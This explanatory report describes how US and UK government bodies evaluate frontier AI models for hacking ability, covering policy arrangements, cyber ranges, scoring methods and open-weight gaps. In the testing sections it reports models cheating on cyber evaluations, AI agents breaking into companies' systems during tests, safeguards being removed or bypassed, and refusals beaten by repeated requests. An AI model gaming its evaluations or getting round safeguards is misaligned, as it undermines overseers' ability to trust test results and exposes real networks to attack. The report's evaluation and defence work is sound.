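1. The developer signs a voluntary agreement. The institute announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The May announcement added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
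2. The developer gives the center access to a model, before or after release. It often supplies a version with some or all of the safeguards removed, because a model that refuses to answer hides what it is able to do.
3. The center's staff test the model, and specialists from other agencies may join them. The developer waives its terms of service so that testers can try to get round any safeguards and look for security holes.
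4. If a test needs secret material, the agencies can run it in a classified environment, which the agreements allow for.
5. The center shares results in confidence with the developer, which can use them to improve its safeguards. The task force also passes findings to partners in the government's national security community, for use in their own work.

The move to classified testing is the least clear part. Neither document explains who decides that a model needs it, or whose computers the model runs on. CAISI's remit is to lead *unclassified* evaluations, so another agency presumably leads the classified ones. The NSA is the obvious candidate for tests of hacking ability.

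The findings go to the developer and the national security agencies, but not directly to the organisations that would have to make any repairs. A company that runs a power station, for example, gets them only if one of those agencies decides to share them. Of the founding members, CISA has the closest ties to such companies.

By the May announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements, including some of leading models unavailable to the public. Developers were therefore handing over models even though no law required them to. It is harder to judge how thorough the tests were, because the announcement does not explain what counts as one evaluation. An evaluation could range from an afternoon of automated questions to several weeks of attempts to break into a simulated company.

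Outsiders can't check this, because most of the results are private. NIST's list of the center's publications contains only about half a dozen assessments of particular models. Most are of Chinese open-weight models, and the center carried out others jointly with Britain's AISI. American developers share their models partly because the results will stay confidential, so the center probably could not publish those results and keep its access.

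### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that created a second route into government, one that deals only with hacking. White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the order, divides the work like this:

| Task | Who leads | Whom they consult | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue binding directives and guidance to protect civilian federal networks, and widen access to AI tools for defence | Homeland Security, through CISA | The White House budget office, the national security adviser and the National Cyber Director | 2 July |
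| Form a clearinghouse that finds and checks software flaws and coordinates their repair | Treasury | The National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA | 2 July |
| Develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability, and a voluntary framework for developers | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and Commerce, through NIST | 1 August |
| Decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model" | The NSA's director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA and others in the Defense Department | None of its own |

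Austin and Barsky (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, wrote that the order gave the NSA and the Treasury central oversight roles, and called this a notable shift for an administration that had largely left AI alone. CAISI had led the government's testing for nearly two years, but the order includes it only through its parent organization, as one of several offices to consult.

Even that role was reduced before the president signed the order. A draft from May had the lead agencies consult the director of NIST directly. The final text made them go through the commerce secretary, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. This gave a politician the chance to shape or delay advice from the government's most experienced testers.

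The Treasury's leading role is also surprising, because CISA already collects reports of software flaws and publishes a list of those that attackers are using. CISA would have been the natural choice to lead a clearinghouse. The Treasury is responsible for the security of the financial sector, and banks have more to spend on cyber security than most industries, but the order does not give a reason for choosing the Treasury.

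#### Which models it covers

Under the order, a model counts as a covered frontier model if its "advanced cyber capabilities" pass a threshold that the NSA's director sets. The order doesn't list models or use a measure such as the computing power used in training. Because the benchmark is classified, people outside government can't work out which models pass. The order also doesn't specify who applies the threshold to a particular model, though presumably the NSA does.

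A model's knowledge of biology or chemistry does not affect whether the order covers it. CAISI and the TRAINS Taskforce remain responsible for those subjects, so a developer with a new general-purpose model may face two sets of government testers with different interests. The order also relies on developers cooperating before release, so in practice it is a scheme for American companies. A Chinese open-weight model might well meet the threshold, but US agencies would not see it before release.

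#### What follows a worrying result

If the NSA concludes that an unreleased model can find and exploit flaws better than almost any human, the developer may offer the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other "trusted partners". Officials can help choose those partners, which might include companies that run critical infrastructure or make software for it. The partners use the model to find flaws in their own systems while attackers still don't have it.

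After that, the developer can release the model. The order rules out any reading that would require a licence, permit or advance approval. A bad result therefore changes who sees the model first, but the order gives the government no power to delay or stop the release or to demand stronger safeguards.

The 30 days end when other trusted partners get the model. The public release may come later, so defenders could have more than a month in total. They could also have less, since "up to 30 days" sets no minimum. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and BGR reports that some people in the industry wanted 14. Ninety days would be long enough for a software company to write a patch, but short for a hospital that has to test it before installing it on every ward.

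The administration defends the voluntary scheme on grounds of speed and competition. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contrasts it with President Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" and argues that the government should work with innovators without stifling them. There is also a practical argument, since a licensing scheme would probably need an act of Congress, while the president could start this one in 60 days.

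The weakness is that a company can stay out when cooperation would hurt it most, such as when a rival is about to release a similar model. But companies may be under more pressure to cooperate than the word "voluntary" suggests. The September request to keep new models from British testers was not binding either, yet it held until the White House relented. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill for contracts and permits can find such requests hard to refuse. This helps the government get access, but it also means that the scheme's limits depend more on what officials choose to ask for than on the text of the order.

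### A framework that outsiders can't read

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the tests were final and that the president's team would discuss them with companies (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Reuters). The White House had invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting the next day. AI agents from two of these companies had recently broken into other companies' systems during tests.

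*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the tests measure how well a model can hack before its wider release, and that the government invites developers to take part but does not require them to. The official did not immediately tell Rozen what the government would measure or how it would report the results. The same day, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House had also refused to disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

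Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A published test is easier to cheat on, since a developer can train a model to do well or badly at those tasks. The details might also show foreign spies which techniques the NSA worries about most. But the June order calls for only the benchmark to be classified, not the framework, which covers matters such as how a developer offers a model, how long the government keeps it and how the two sides choose trusted partners. Publishing those rules would reveal little about the tests and would let the operator of a regional power grid find out whether it could become a trusted partner.

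The secrecy also makes it hard to tell which agency runs the tests. The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of developing them, but the Treasury has no obvious team to run them. CAISSI "plays a role" in the framework, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Most likely, CAISSI runs the unclassified tests, as it already did under its own agreements, and the NSA runs the classified ones and compares the result with its threshold.

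#### What is known of the NSA's part

The public record shows more about the NSA's role than about its results. The agency has been a member of TRAINS since the start, helps to develop the classified benchmark, advises the Treasury on the clearinghouse and sets the threshold. A classified process is meant to protect details such as how many models the agency has tested, which ones passed and what they broke into.

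Stories about secret tests will still get out, usually second-hand, and they need careful reading. A model that "broke into a classified system" may have attacked a live network from outside with no help, or it may have attacked a laboratory copy after testers gave it the source code and an ordinary user's password. Both results would matter to the NSA, which has to worry about dishonest employees as well as foreign hackers, but only the live attack would mean that anyone with the model could do the same without inside access.

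One case from June shows how unevenly the government shared access to the models themselves. Anthropic's Mythos model is very good at finding previously unknown software flaws. On 11 June, nine days after the order told CISA to help others get access to covered frontier models, the White House was still discussing whether CISA should have Mythos. *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reports that officials had considered letting the agency scan federal networks with it. CISA can order civilian departments to repair flaws, so it makes little sense for it to be among the last to get the best tool for finding them.

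### The White House moves in

CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job, with no public reason given, according to *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026). The deadline for the framework was less than two weeks away.

Control of the center had begun to shift to the White House before Fall left. Around April, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help run it: Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters took these details from the news site The Information, whose White House source blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

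The complaint was believable, because under the June order the center's advice had to go from NIST to the commerce secretary and then to three other agencies, all within 60 days. Bringing the center's leaders closer to the decisions should make the advice arrive sooner. But the order treated NIST, the National Cyber Director (Cairncross) and the science adviser (Kratsios) as separate sources of advice. If the center's leaders work for Cairncross and Kratsios, the NSA gets fewer independent opinions before it decides what counts as dangerous.

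In November the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center has always answered to a politician, the commerce secretary, who had already changed its name and priorities. The story, which PBS News ran as *AP sources* (2026), therefore overstates the center's earlier freedom by calling it an independent division of the Commerce Department. Reporting to the White House would bring its testers closer to people who want American companies to win the AI race and who might not welcome a finding that an American model is unsafe.

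*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) adds that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research. Any halt was temporary or did not cover guidance, because by early December NIST's list included two new documents under the CAISSI name: one on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027, so someone at the center is planning for next year. But neither document reports test results for an American frontier model, and White House pressure would matter most for such results.

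Turnover extends beyond the center. On 24 November, *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) described a shake-up among the administration's top cyber security officials and a "leadership vacuum". Each new arrangement since June has relied on senior people who know one another, so frequent departures probably do more damage here than they would in a system with settled rules.

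### The Super Intelligence Force and CISA

President Trump announced the third arrangement, the Super Intelligence Force, on social media on 4 October, a few days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The task force will "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with critical infrastructure organisations, AI firms and civil society groups, according to the announcement, quoted in Geller (2026), *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that it had adopted a charter by 15 October. In the same month Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his "AI czar" to coordinate federal AI efforts.

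Coordinating with critical infrastructure organisations is largely what CISA does, yet Geller found no sign of the agency in the announcement. A month later, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force. Experts told him that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure.

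This is evidence about CISA's standing more than its daily work. Its staff could be helping the force in private, and the administration has not excluded the agency entirely. The June order gave CISA several jobs, and in October CISA published guidance with the NSA and CAISSI. But a water plant operator who reads the announcement would not learn that CISA has anything to do with AI. That matters because CISA relies mostly on persuasion to get companies to act.

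#### An agency with fewer people

Staffing is part of the explanation, as CISA lost roughly a third of its workforce in 2025. According to ASIS's *CISA's Effectiveness Erodes*, citing the news site CyberScoop, the agency laid off almost everyone in its Stakeholder Engagement Division, which handled partnerships with companies. It also slashed the budget of a center that helps state and local governments share warnings about attacks. An anonymous source told CyberScoop that regional offices had lost the people who built trust with private companies.

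These were bad cuts to make just before AI models became good at hacking. A malware analyst can move to another agency and be useful within weeks, but it takes years to replace someone who knows the security managers at forty small utilities and can get them to answer a call.

Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber security in President Obama's White House, told Axios in May that CISA would normally tell policymakers how threats were changing and how industry was responding, but that it lacked "the bench strength" to join the conversation (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). Jen Easterly, who ran CISA under President Biden, wanted the government to empower the agency to work with AI developers, software makers and infrastructure operators to find and fix the most serious flaws before adversaries could use them.

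Both were officials in Democratic administrations, and Easterly was defending her old agency. Still, their accounts complement each other. The White House has a reason to leave out a weak CISA, and Congress and good applicants then have less reason to help rebuild it.

### What the GAO found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates the government's work on behalf of Congress, assessed AI and cyber security by reviewing documents, interviewing agencies and companies, and holding a meeting of experts over several days. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) found no widely accepted criteria for judging how well generative AI can attack or defend. The term covers models that produce text, code or images, including all those that CAISI and the NSA test.

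That finding is a problem for the secret benchmark, because the government has set a threshold for dangerous hacking ability in a field that has not agreed how to measure it. The NSA may well have a better method than anyone else, but outside researchers can't test it and other countries can't adopt it. Developers can't compare the result with their own tests unless the NSA shares enough detail. The order allows the agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

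Several of the experts GAO consulted also named fragmented regulation and too little data sharing as major problems. The assessment offers 16 policy options for legislators, agencies and companies, including better sharing of threat information, more environments for testing AI, and a requirement that a person approve important actions by AI security tools. Its summary does not assign the lead to CISA, the NSA or CAISSI, so it does not support any side in that dispute.

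### A civilian lead or an NSA lead?

The strongest argument for having the NSA test models is that it knows what skilled attackers can do. To decide whether a model is dangerous, testers need to compare it with expert hackers, and the NSA employs many of them. It also has intelligence on the tools that hostile states already use. A model that repeats an old Russian technique is less alarming than one that invents a new technique, and few people outside the intelligence agencies could tell the difference. The NSA also has secure computers for holding a model that thieves would want to copy, and it can start now, while CISA would need years to rebuild.

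But early access to a model that finds unknown flaws would also help the NSA hack foreign targets. The order provides for confidentiality for developers and limits on how the government uses their models, but it doesn't restrict that use to defence. Software makers might suspect the NSA would keep the best flaws for itself. Foreign governments have more reason to worry, since they run much of the same software and might be the targets.

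Secrecy also slows repairs. Suppose the NSA learns from a classified test that a new model can take over a common type of factory controller. Before the agency can warn the factories, officials have to remove anything that reveals how they found out. Most of the people who would receive the warning have no security clearance and have never spoken to the NSA.

A civilian agency is better suited to this part of the work. CISA can publish a warning on the day it confirms a flaw, order civilian departments to install the patch, and reach companies that don't want to deal with an intelligence agency. In August, an outside report recommended that the government make AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge of protecting models and data centers. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, explains that this would give the industry access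 to a range of federal services and tools. It would also make CISA the developers' regular contact on security, which might give the agency access to new models without a White House debate each time.

The attacks that GAO describes are another reason for a civilian lead, at least for now. In February 2026 a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to exploit stolen passwords on a large scale. The attack worked on devices with weak passwords and no second check on who was logging in. The victims needed someone to persuade them to turn on a basic protection, and a secret benchmark would not have helped them. In June another attacker used AI agents to develop malicious software that security products would miss, which is closer to what the NSA studies. GAO took both cases from industry reports, so they are weak evidence about undetected attacks by states.

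CAISI would be a third candidate. It is civilian, has agreements with the main developers, has completed more than 40 evaluations, and gains nothing from leaving flaws unpatched. But it is small, had no permanent director in November, and has never been responsible for defending anything. It could reasonably lead the testing, but someone else would have to act on the results.

There is a strong case for having the NSA measure hacking ability, and a weak one for giving it almost any of the work that follows. The June order comes close to that division on paper, since the NSA's director sets the threshold while CISA and the Treasury handle directives and repairs. However, the civilian agencies have lost staff, standing or both since the government started building these arrangements. Giving CISA a seat on the Super Intelligence Force would be quick and cheap, but it would help less than replacing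 the staff who knew whom to call at a small water company.

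## Testing how well AI models can hack

Most public knowledge of how governments measure AI models' hacking ability comes from Britain, because AISI publishes many of its scores and much of its method, while the NSA's benchmark is secret and the US center keeps most of its results private. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that the best models in early 2024 completed apprentice-level hacking tasks just over 10% of the time. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that, a year after the trends report came out, the two OpenAI models took over a well-protected practice network in every run they completed. It is hard to tell what such a result means for a hospital or a power company, because their networks differ from anything AISI has built.

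### From access to a score

A test starts when a developer lets AISI run a model, usually before release. AISI receives a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during development, which the developer may keep improving. AISI tested one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and soon received a newer checkpoint that was better at hacking, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A score can therefore go out of date even if the developer hasn't announced a new model.

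The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it runs most hacking tests with developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that detect hacking requests, disabled so that it can measure the most a model can do. Customers cannot get the models in this form, but an attacker may get round the filter or steal the model. AISI tests separately how hard the safeguards are to beat. By December 2025 it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tried, although it reported a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed between two models released six months apart. Hacking scores don't account for that effort, so they can't show what an ordinary customer could do.

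The model's first tasks are short exercises in a single skill. Many follow the format of capture the flag, a training game in which a hacker has to break into a program or website to read a hidden piece of text, the flag. Marking is simple because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. The skills include reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), breaking weak encryption and exploiting flaws in websites. AISI has 96 such tasks and uses 70 of them for comparisons over time. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the 70 consist of:

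- 18 for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst;
- 25 for an apprentice with one to three years' experience;
- 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years;
- 8 for an expert with more than ten years.

No model could complete an expert-level hacking task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at such tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level within weeks. AISI believes hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general improvements in programming and working autonomously, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, developers can't keep a model from becoming good at hacking just by leaving hacking out of its training.

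An attack may take dozens of steps on several machines, so a model that does well at separate exercises may still be unable to carry one out. AISI therefore also tests models in a cyber range, a simulated network where each model is given a goal and hours to work alone. The testers record how far each model gets and how many tokens it uses. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and a token budget limits how much the model can read and write during a run.

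Testers also have to check how the model got its answers. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. For instance, a model that finds the flag in a forgotten file would get full marks without hacking anything. AISI has released tools that help testers search the record of a run, since nobody could read 100 million tokens in full.

AISI then publishes some of the results, and the NCSC advises organisations on how to respond. After the December result, Peter Haigh argued in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risks for every organisation.

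### What the NCSC contributes

AISI and the NCSC have only partly disclosed how they divide this work. Outsiders can only infer the rest of the NCSC's role from what each body is good at.

| Stage | AISI's part | NCSC's part | Basis for the NCSC's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | Defines the abilities an attacker would need | Helps to identify the most harmful kinds of attack | Documented |
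| Access and safeguards | Arranges both with the developer | Probably none | Inferred |
| Short tasks | Prepares and runs them | May advise on which skills real attackers lack | Inferred |
| Cyber range | Builds it with contractors and runs it | Advises on the harder ranges | Documented |
| Keeping the model contained | Runs and monitors the sandbox | Helped to strengthen security in autumn 2026 | Documented |
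| Judging the result | Compares it with earlier models and human experts | Staff with security clearance could compare it with the methods of hostile states | Inferred |
| Reporting | Publishes scores and methods | Publishes advice | Documented |

The help with containment came after AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests because of the summer's incident. It had resumed most testing by October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

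The NCSC's most distinctive asset is its secret knowledge of what attackers can already do. There is less public evidence of the NCSC sharing this knowledge with AISI than of its other contributions to testing. But even if AISI based tasks on this knowledge, there would be little public trace, because AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks private to prevent misuse.

Private companies do some of the work one might expect of a cyber security agency. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that SpecterOps, an American security company, helped AISI build its hardest range, while the NCSC helped review the security architecture. That seems a sensible use of the government's few specialists, since reviewing a network takes much less time than building one.

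### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company. It has about 20 computers on four subnets, which are sections of a network with limited connections between them. The model starts with access to the network, as if someone had already stolen an employee's password. It then has to complete a chain of 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

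AISI's engineers planted the flaws that make up the route, so they can count how many steps a model completes even if it doesn't finish. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. AISI says a run with the full budget of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85. That is a low price for half of a 20-hour job, though an attacker might gain little from an incomplete attack.

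Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. By July, four publicly released closed models had finished, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Model | Release | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | None in 10 |
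| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 in 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | April 2026 | – | 6 in 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | 3 in 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 in 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models of similar ability. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as three successes against six about a quarter of the time.

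The evidence that the newer version was better comes mostly from another range, Cooling Tower, which includes computers that control industrial equipment. AISI reports that the first version never completed this range, while the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier failure showed almost nothing about Mythos's ability to attack industrial controls, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

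### Zero Energy

Once models could finish The Last Ones, AISI built a series of new, harder ranges. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Nobody planted a route through it, and the testers did not know in advance whether or how an intruder could get in.

The company has three separate groups of accounts, for the office, network management and research, so that an intruder who controls one group does not automatically control the others. Administrators use a dedicated computer for their most sensitive work. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and security software looks for malicious activity.

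The model starts on a networked computer with common hacking tools but no username or password for the network. Its goal is to get a scrambled copy of the research administrator's password, which on a Windows network can often be used in place of the password. Zorz reports that the models received only this objective. They formed and tested hypotheses about how the protected services worked, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour in its earlier ranges.

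OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. Its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

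GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, but this does not prove that it would always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of doing the same. Luck cannot plausibly explain the difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, however.

A more important problem is that the range's router was misconfigured, which let the model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network. AISI had intended the model to break into the company's outward-facing computers before it could reach protected services, but the disguise let it skip that step. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that makes stored logins harder to steal, because it did not work well in the simulation. Some of the company's defences were therefore weaker than they appeared. GPT-5.6 Sol made no useful progress against the same weakened network,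 so these flaws undermine the comparison between models less than they undermine the claim about how secure the network was.

### Time horizons

AISI also tries to express progress as a length of time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method. Testers give a model many tasks of different lengths and fit a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is:

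P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time an expert needs for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply its chances fall as tasks get longer. AISI now mostly uses a stricter success rate of 80% (P = 0.8), which gives a shorter horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/b). For a hypothetical model with an h of 60 minutes and a b of 1, the 80% horizon would be 15 minutes.

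AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from autumn 2025, at 16 minutes. To project such a figure forward, one assumes that horizons double at a steady rate:

later horizon = starting horizon × 2^(months passed / doubling time)

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months. At that rate, 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes in a year. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, using models released since late 2024, which would raise the figure after a year to about 94 minutes. A few months' difference in the doubling time therefore greatly changes how long the NCSC has to prepare.

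AISI published the eight-month figure as an upper bound, meaning the true doubling time was probably eight months or less. Later results supported this. Even at the faster rate, Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon would take about 23 months to reach eight hours. Mythos Preview came out just over six months after Sonnet 4.5 and solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and the sixth when AISI lifted the token limit. The calculation slightly overstates the jump because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking when it came out, but both new models were well above AISI's trend line.

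AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so if a model never fails, testers can't tell how long a task would have to be before the model started to fail. To keep calculating time horizons, AISI had to limit models to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget for The Last Ones. Without that limit, models succeeded too often for the method to work.

The estimates have other weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and asked experts to guess how long the rest would take. Only a few people have attempted the six longest tasks. The trend is also based on few models, though leaving out any one of them still gives a February estimate of between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

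Other researchers have found similar rates. METR's figures for software engineering imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. For hacking, Lyptus Research worked with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These studies share a method, so they could share its faults. But they use different tasks and people, so they would be unlikely to all find rapid growth if the true rate were slow.

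### How far behind are open-weight models?

A time horizon shows what the best models can do for people with access to them. The NCSC also cares about when anyone will be able to download a similar model. AISI measures this delay by taking an open-weight model, finding the earlier closed model that performed about as well, and counting the months between their releases.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the four-month-old Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but in the cyber ranges it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI's headline gap of four to seven months comes from these comparisons. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other model in the study, was five months behind on short tasks. In The Last Ones, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and already behind the best models, so DeepSeek was more than seven months behind on longer attacks.

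A model can fall behind in the ranges because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan, and AISI notes that step counts can't distinguish between these causes. The difference matters for forecasts because developers are trying to make agents better at long tasks, which customers will pay for. An open-weight model that improved at long tasks might also become a better hacker without anyone intending it.

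Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, arrived a month after GLM-5.2 and averaged 17 steps in The Last Ones, one more than Opus 4.6 five months earlier. It also completed the attack once, three months after Mythos became the first model to do so. UK and US testers still correctly judged it "significantly below" the leading models, which had improved so much since the spring that a model only a few months behind could do much worse.

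Open-weight models are also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of The Last Ones would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.6. Repeating the same attack won't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step, but an attacker could instead try 70 different companies and would need only one of them to be easy to hack.

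Safeguards did little to slow the testers. DeepSeek sometimes refused a task, but the testers could get past a refusal by repeating the request a few times.

### The American center's methods

AISI and the US center, then called CAISI, jointly assessed Kimi K3. The assessment includes CAISI's own scoring method, which combines results from many public and private tests into one number, whereas AISI mostly reports separate results for each kind of test. CAISI's method borrows from item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate from the same set of answers. This makes it possible to compare models on one scale even if they took slightly different tests.

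On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the lower-scoring model has a 50% chance (odds of one to one), the higher-scoring model has about a 91% chance (ten to one). A single score helps officials compare two models quickly, but they could miss a model that is poor overall and excellent at one dangerous thing.

The scale was less reliable than usual for Kimi K3. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, so CAISI had to base the model's score on a single benchmark, ExploitBench. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. It earns partial credit for progress, such as crashing the program or gaining control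 of its memory. The most serious outcome is running any code the attacker chooses.

Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never ran its own code, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. ExploitBench tests a narrower skill than AISI's ranges, but one of direct interest to cyber security agencies. A model with that skill could help attackers more quickly turn a new patch into an attack on anyone who has not installed it.

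UK AISI and CAISI published the assessment on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to publish the weights. This gave defenders a few days' notice that anyone would soon be able to download a model that could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network. That is not enough time to do much, but most open-weight models have come with no official warning.

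#### Measuring help to a human attacker

In all these tests the model works alone, but real attackers can steer it, correct its mistakes and do the parts that are hard for it. Uplift is the extra success that people gain from using a model, and AISI did not measure it in Zero Energy. In November 2026 the US center, by then called CAISSI, asked for comments on a draft about how to measure uplift. NIST announced the request in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" is the center's new term for AI.

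Researchers usually measure uplift by randomly dividing people into two groups, giving only one group the model, and comparing how both do on the same task. In a biology study, for example, AISI found that non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for producing a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded (an invented figure), about 54% of the group with AI would have succeeded.

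An uplift study of hacking could help the NCSC learn whether a model mostly helps beginners or makes experts faster. The two cases call for different warnings. But these studies need dozens of volunteers, several weeks and a new set of tasks, so developers may release a better model before the results are ready. Tests of models working alone will probably remain the main source of early warning, with uplift studies used to check whether the models flagged by those tests are a real concern.

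### Testing across borders

Institutes in different countries can get different results for the same model simply because they set it up differently. The UK and US institutes began to deal with this in 2024, when they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

The international network's joint exercise of July 2025 extended the effort to AI agents, with Britain leading the cyber security part. Its aim of improving test methods was more modest than ranking models, but AISI's later tests suggest it was the right one. In a study with Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, AISI found that recent models solve more cyber tasks when given larger token budgets. Two institutes that choose different budgets could therefore disagree about whether a model is dangerous, even if both run their tests correctly.

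Agents are also difficult to test because each decision affects all the later ones. An agent that misreads a tool's output in its third step may spend the next ten hours in the wrong part of the target system, whereas a chatbot that misreads one question loses only one mark. Members of the network have kept working on such problems, most recently at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026.

Britain has also made agreements with individual countries. On 25 May 2026 its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and Australia's assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, signed a memorandum of understanding between their AI institutes in Canberra. According to *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* (2026), a British government press release, the institutes will share information about frontier models, including how people could use them in cyber attacks and defence. They will also share research,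 develop good practice in testing and allow staff exchanges.

The staff exchanges may be the most useful part of the agreement. Much of the skill in testing is in making small decisions, such as when to give a stuck model another attempt, and people learn this more easily from colleagues than from a handbook. The agreement also links Australia's young institute to AISI, which has far more experience with unreleased models. It doesn't necessarily give the Australian institute access to those models, because developers share them with AISI on their own terms.

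The announcement gives no role to either country's cyber security agency. The agencies may not need one, because Britain and Australia both belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, with the United States, Canada and New Zealand, and their agencies have shared intelligence for decades. But if the institutes share their results separately, someone in each country still has to combine those results with the agencies' intelligence.

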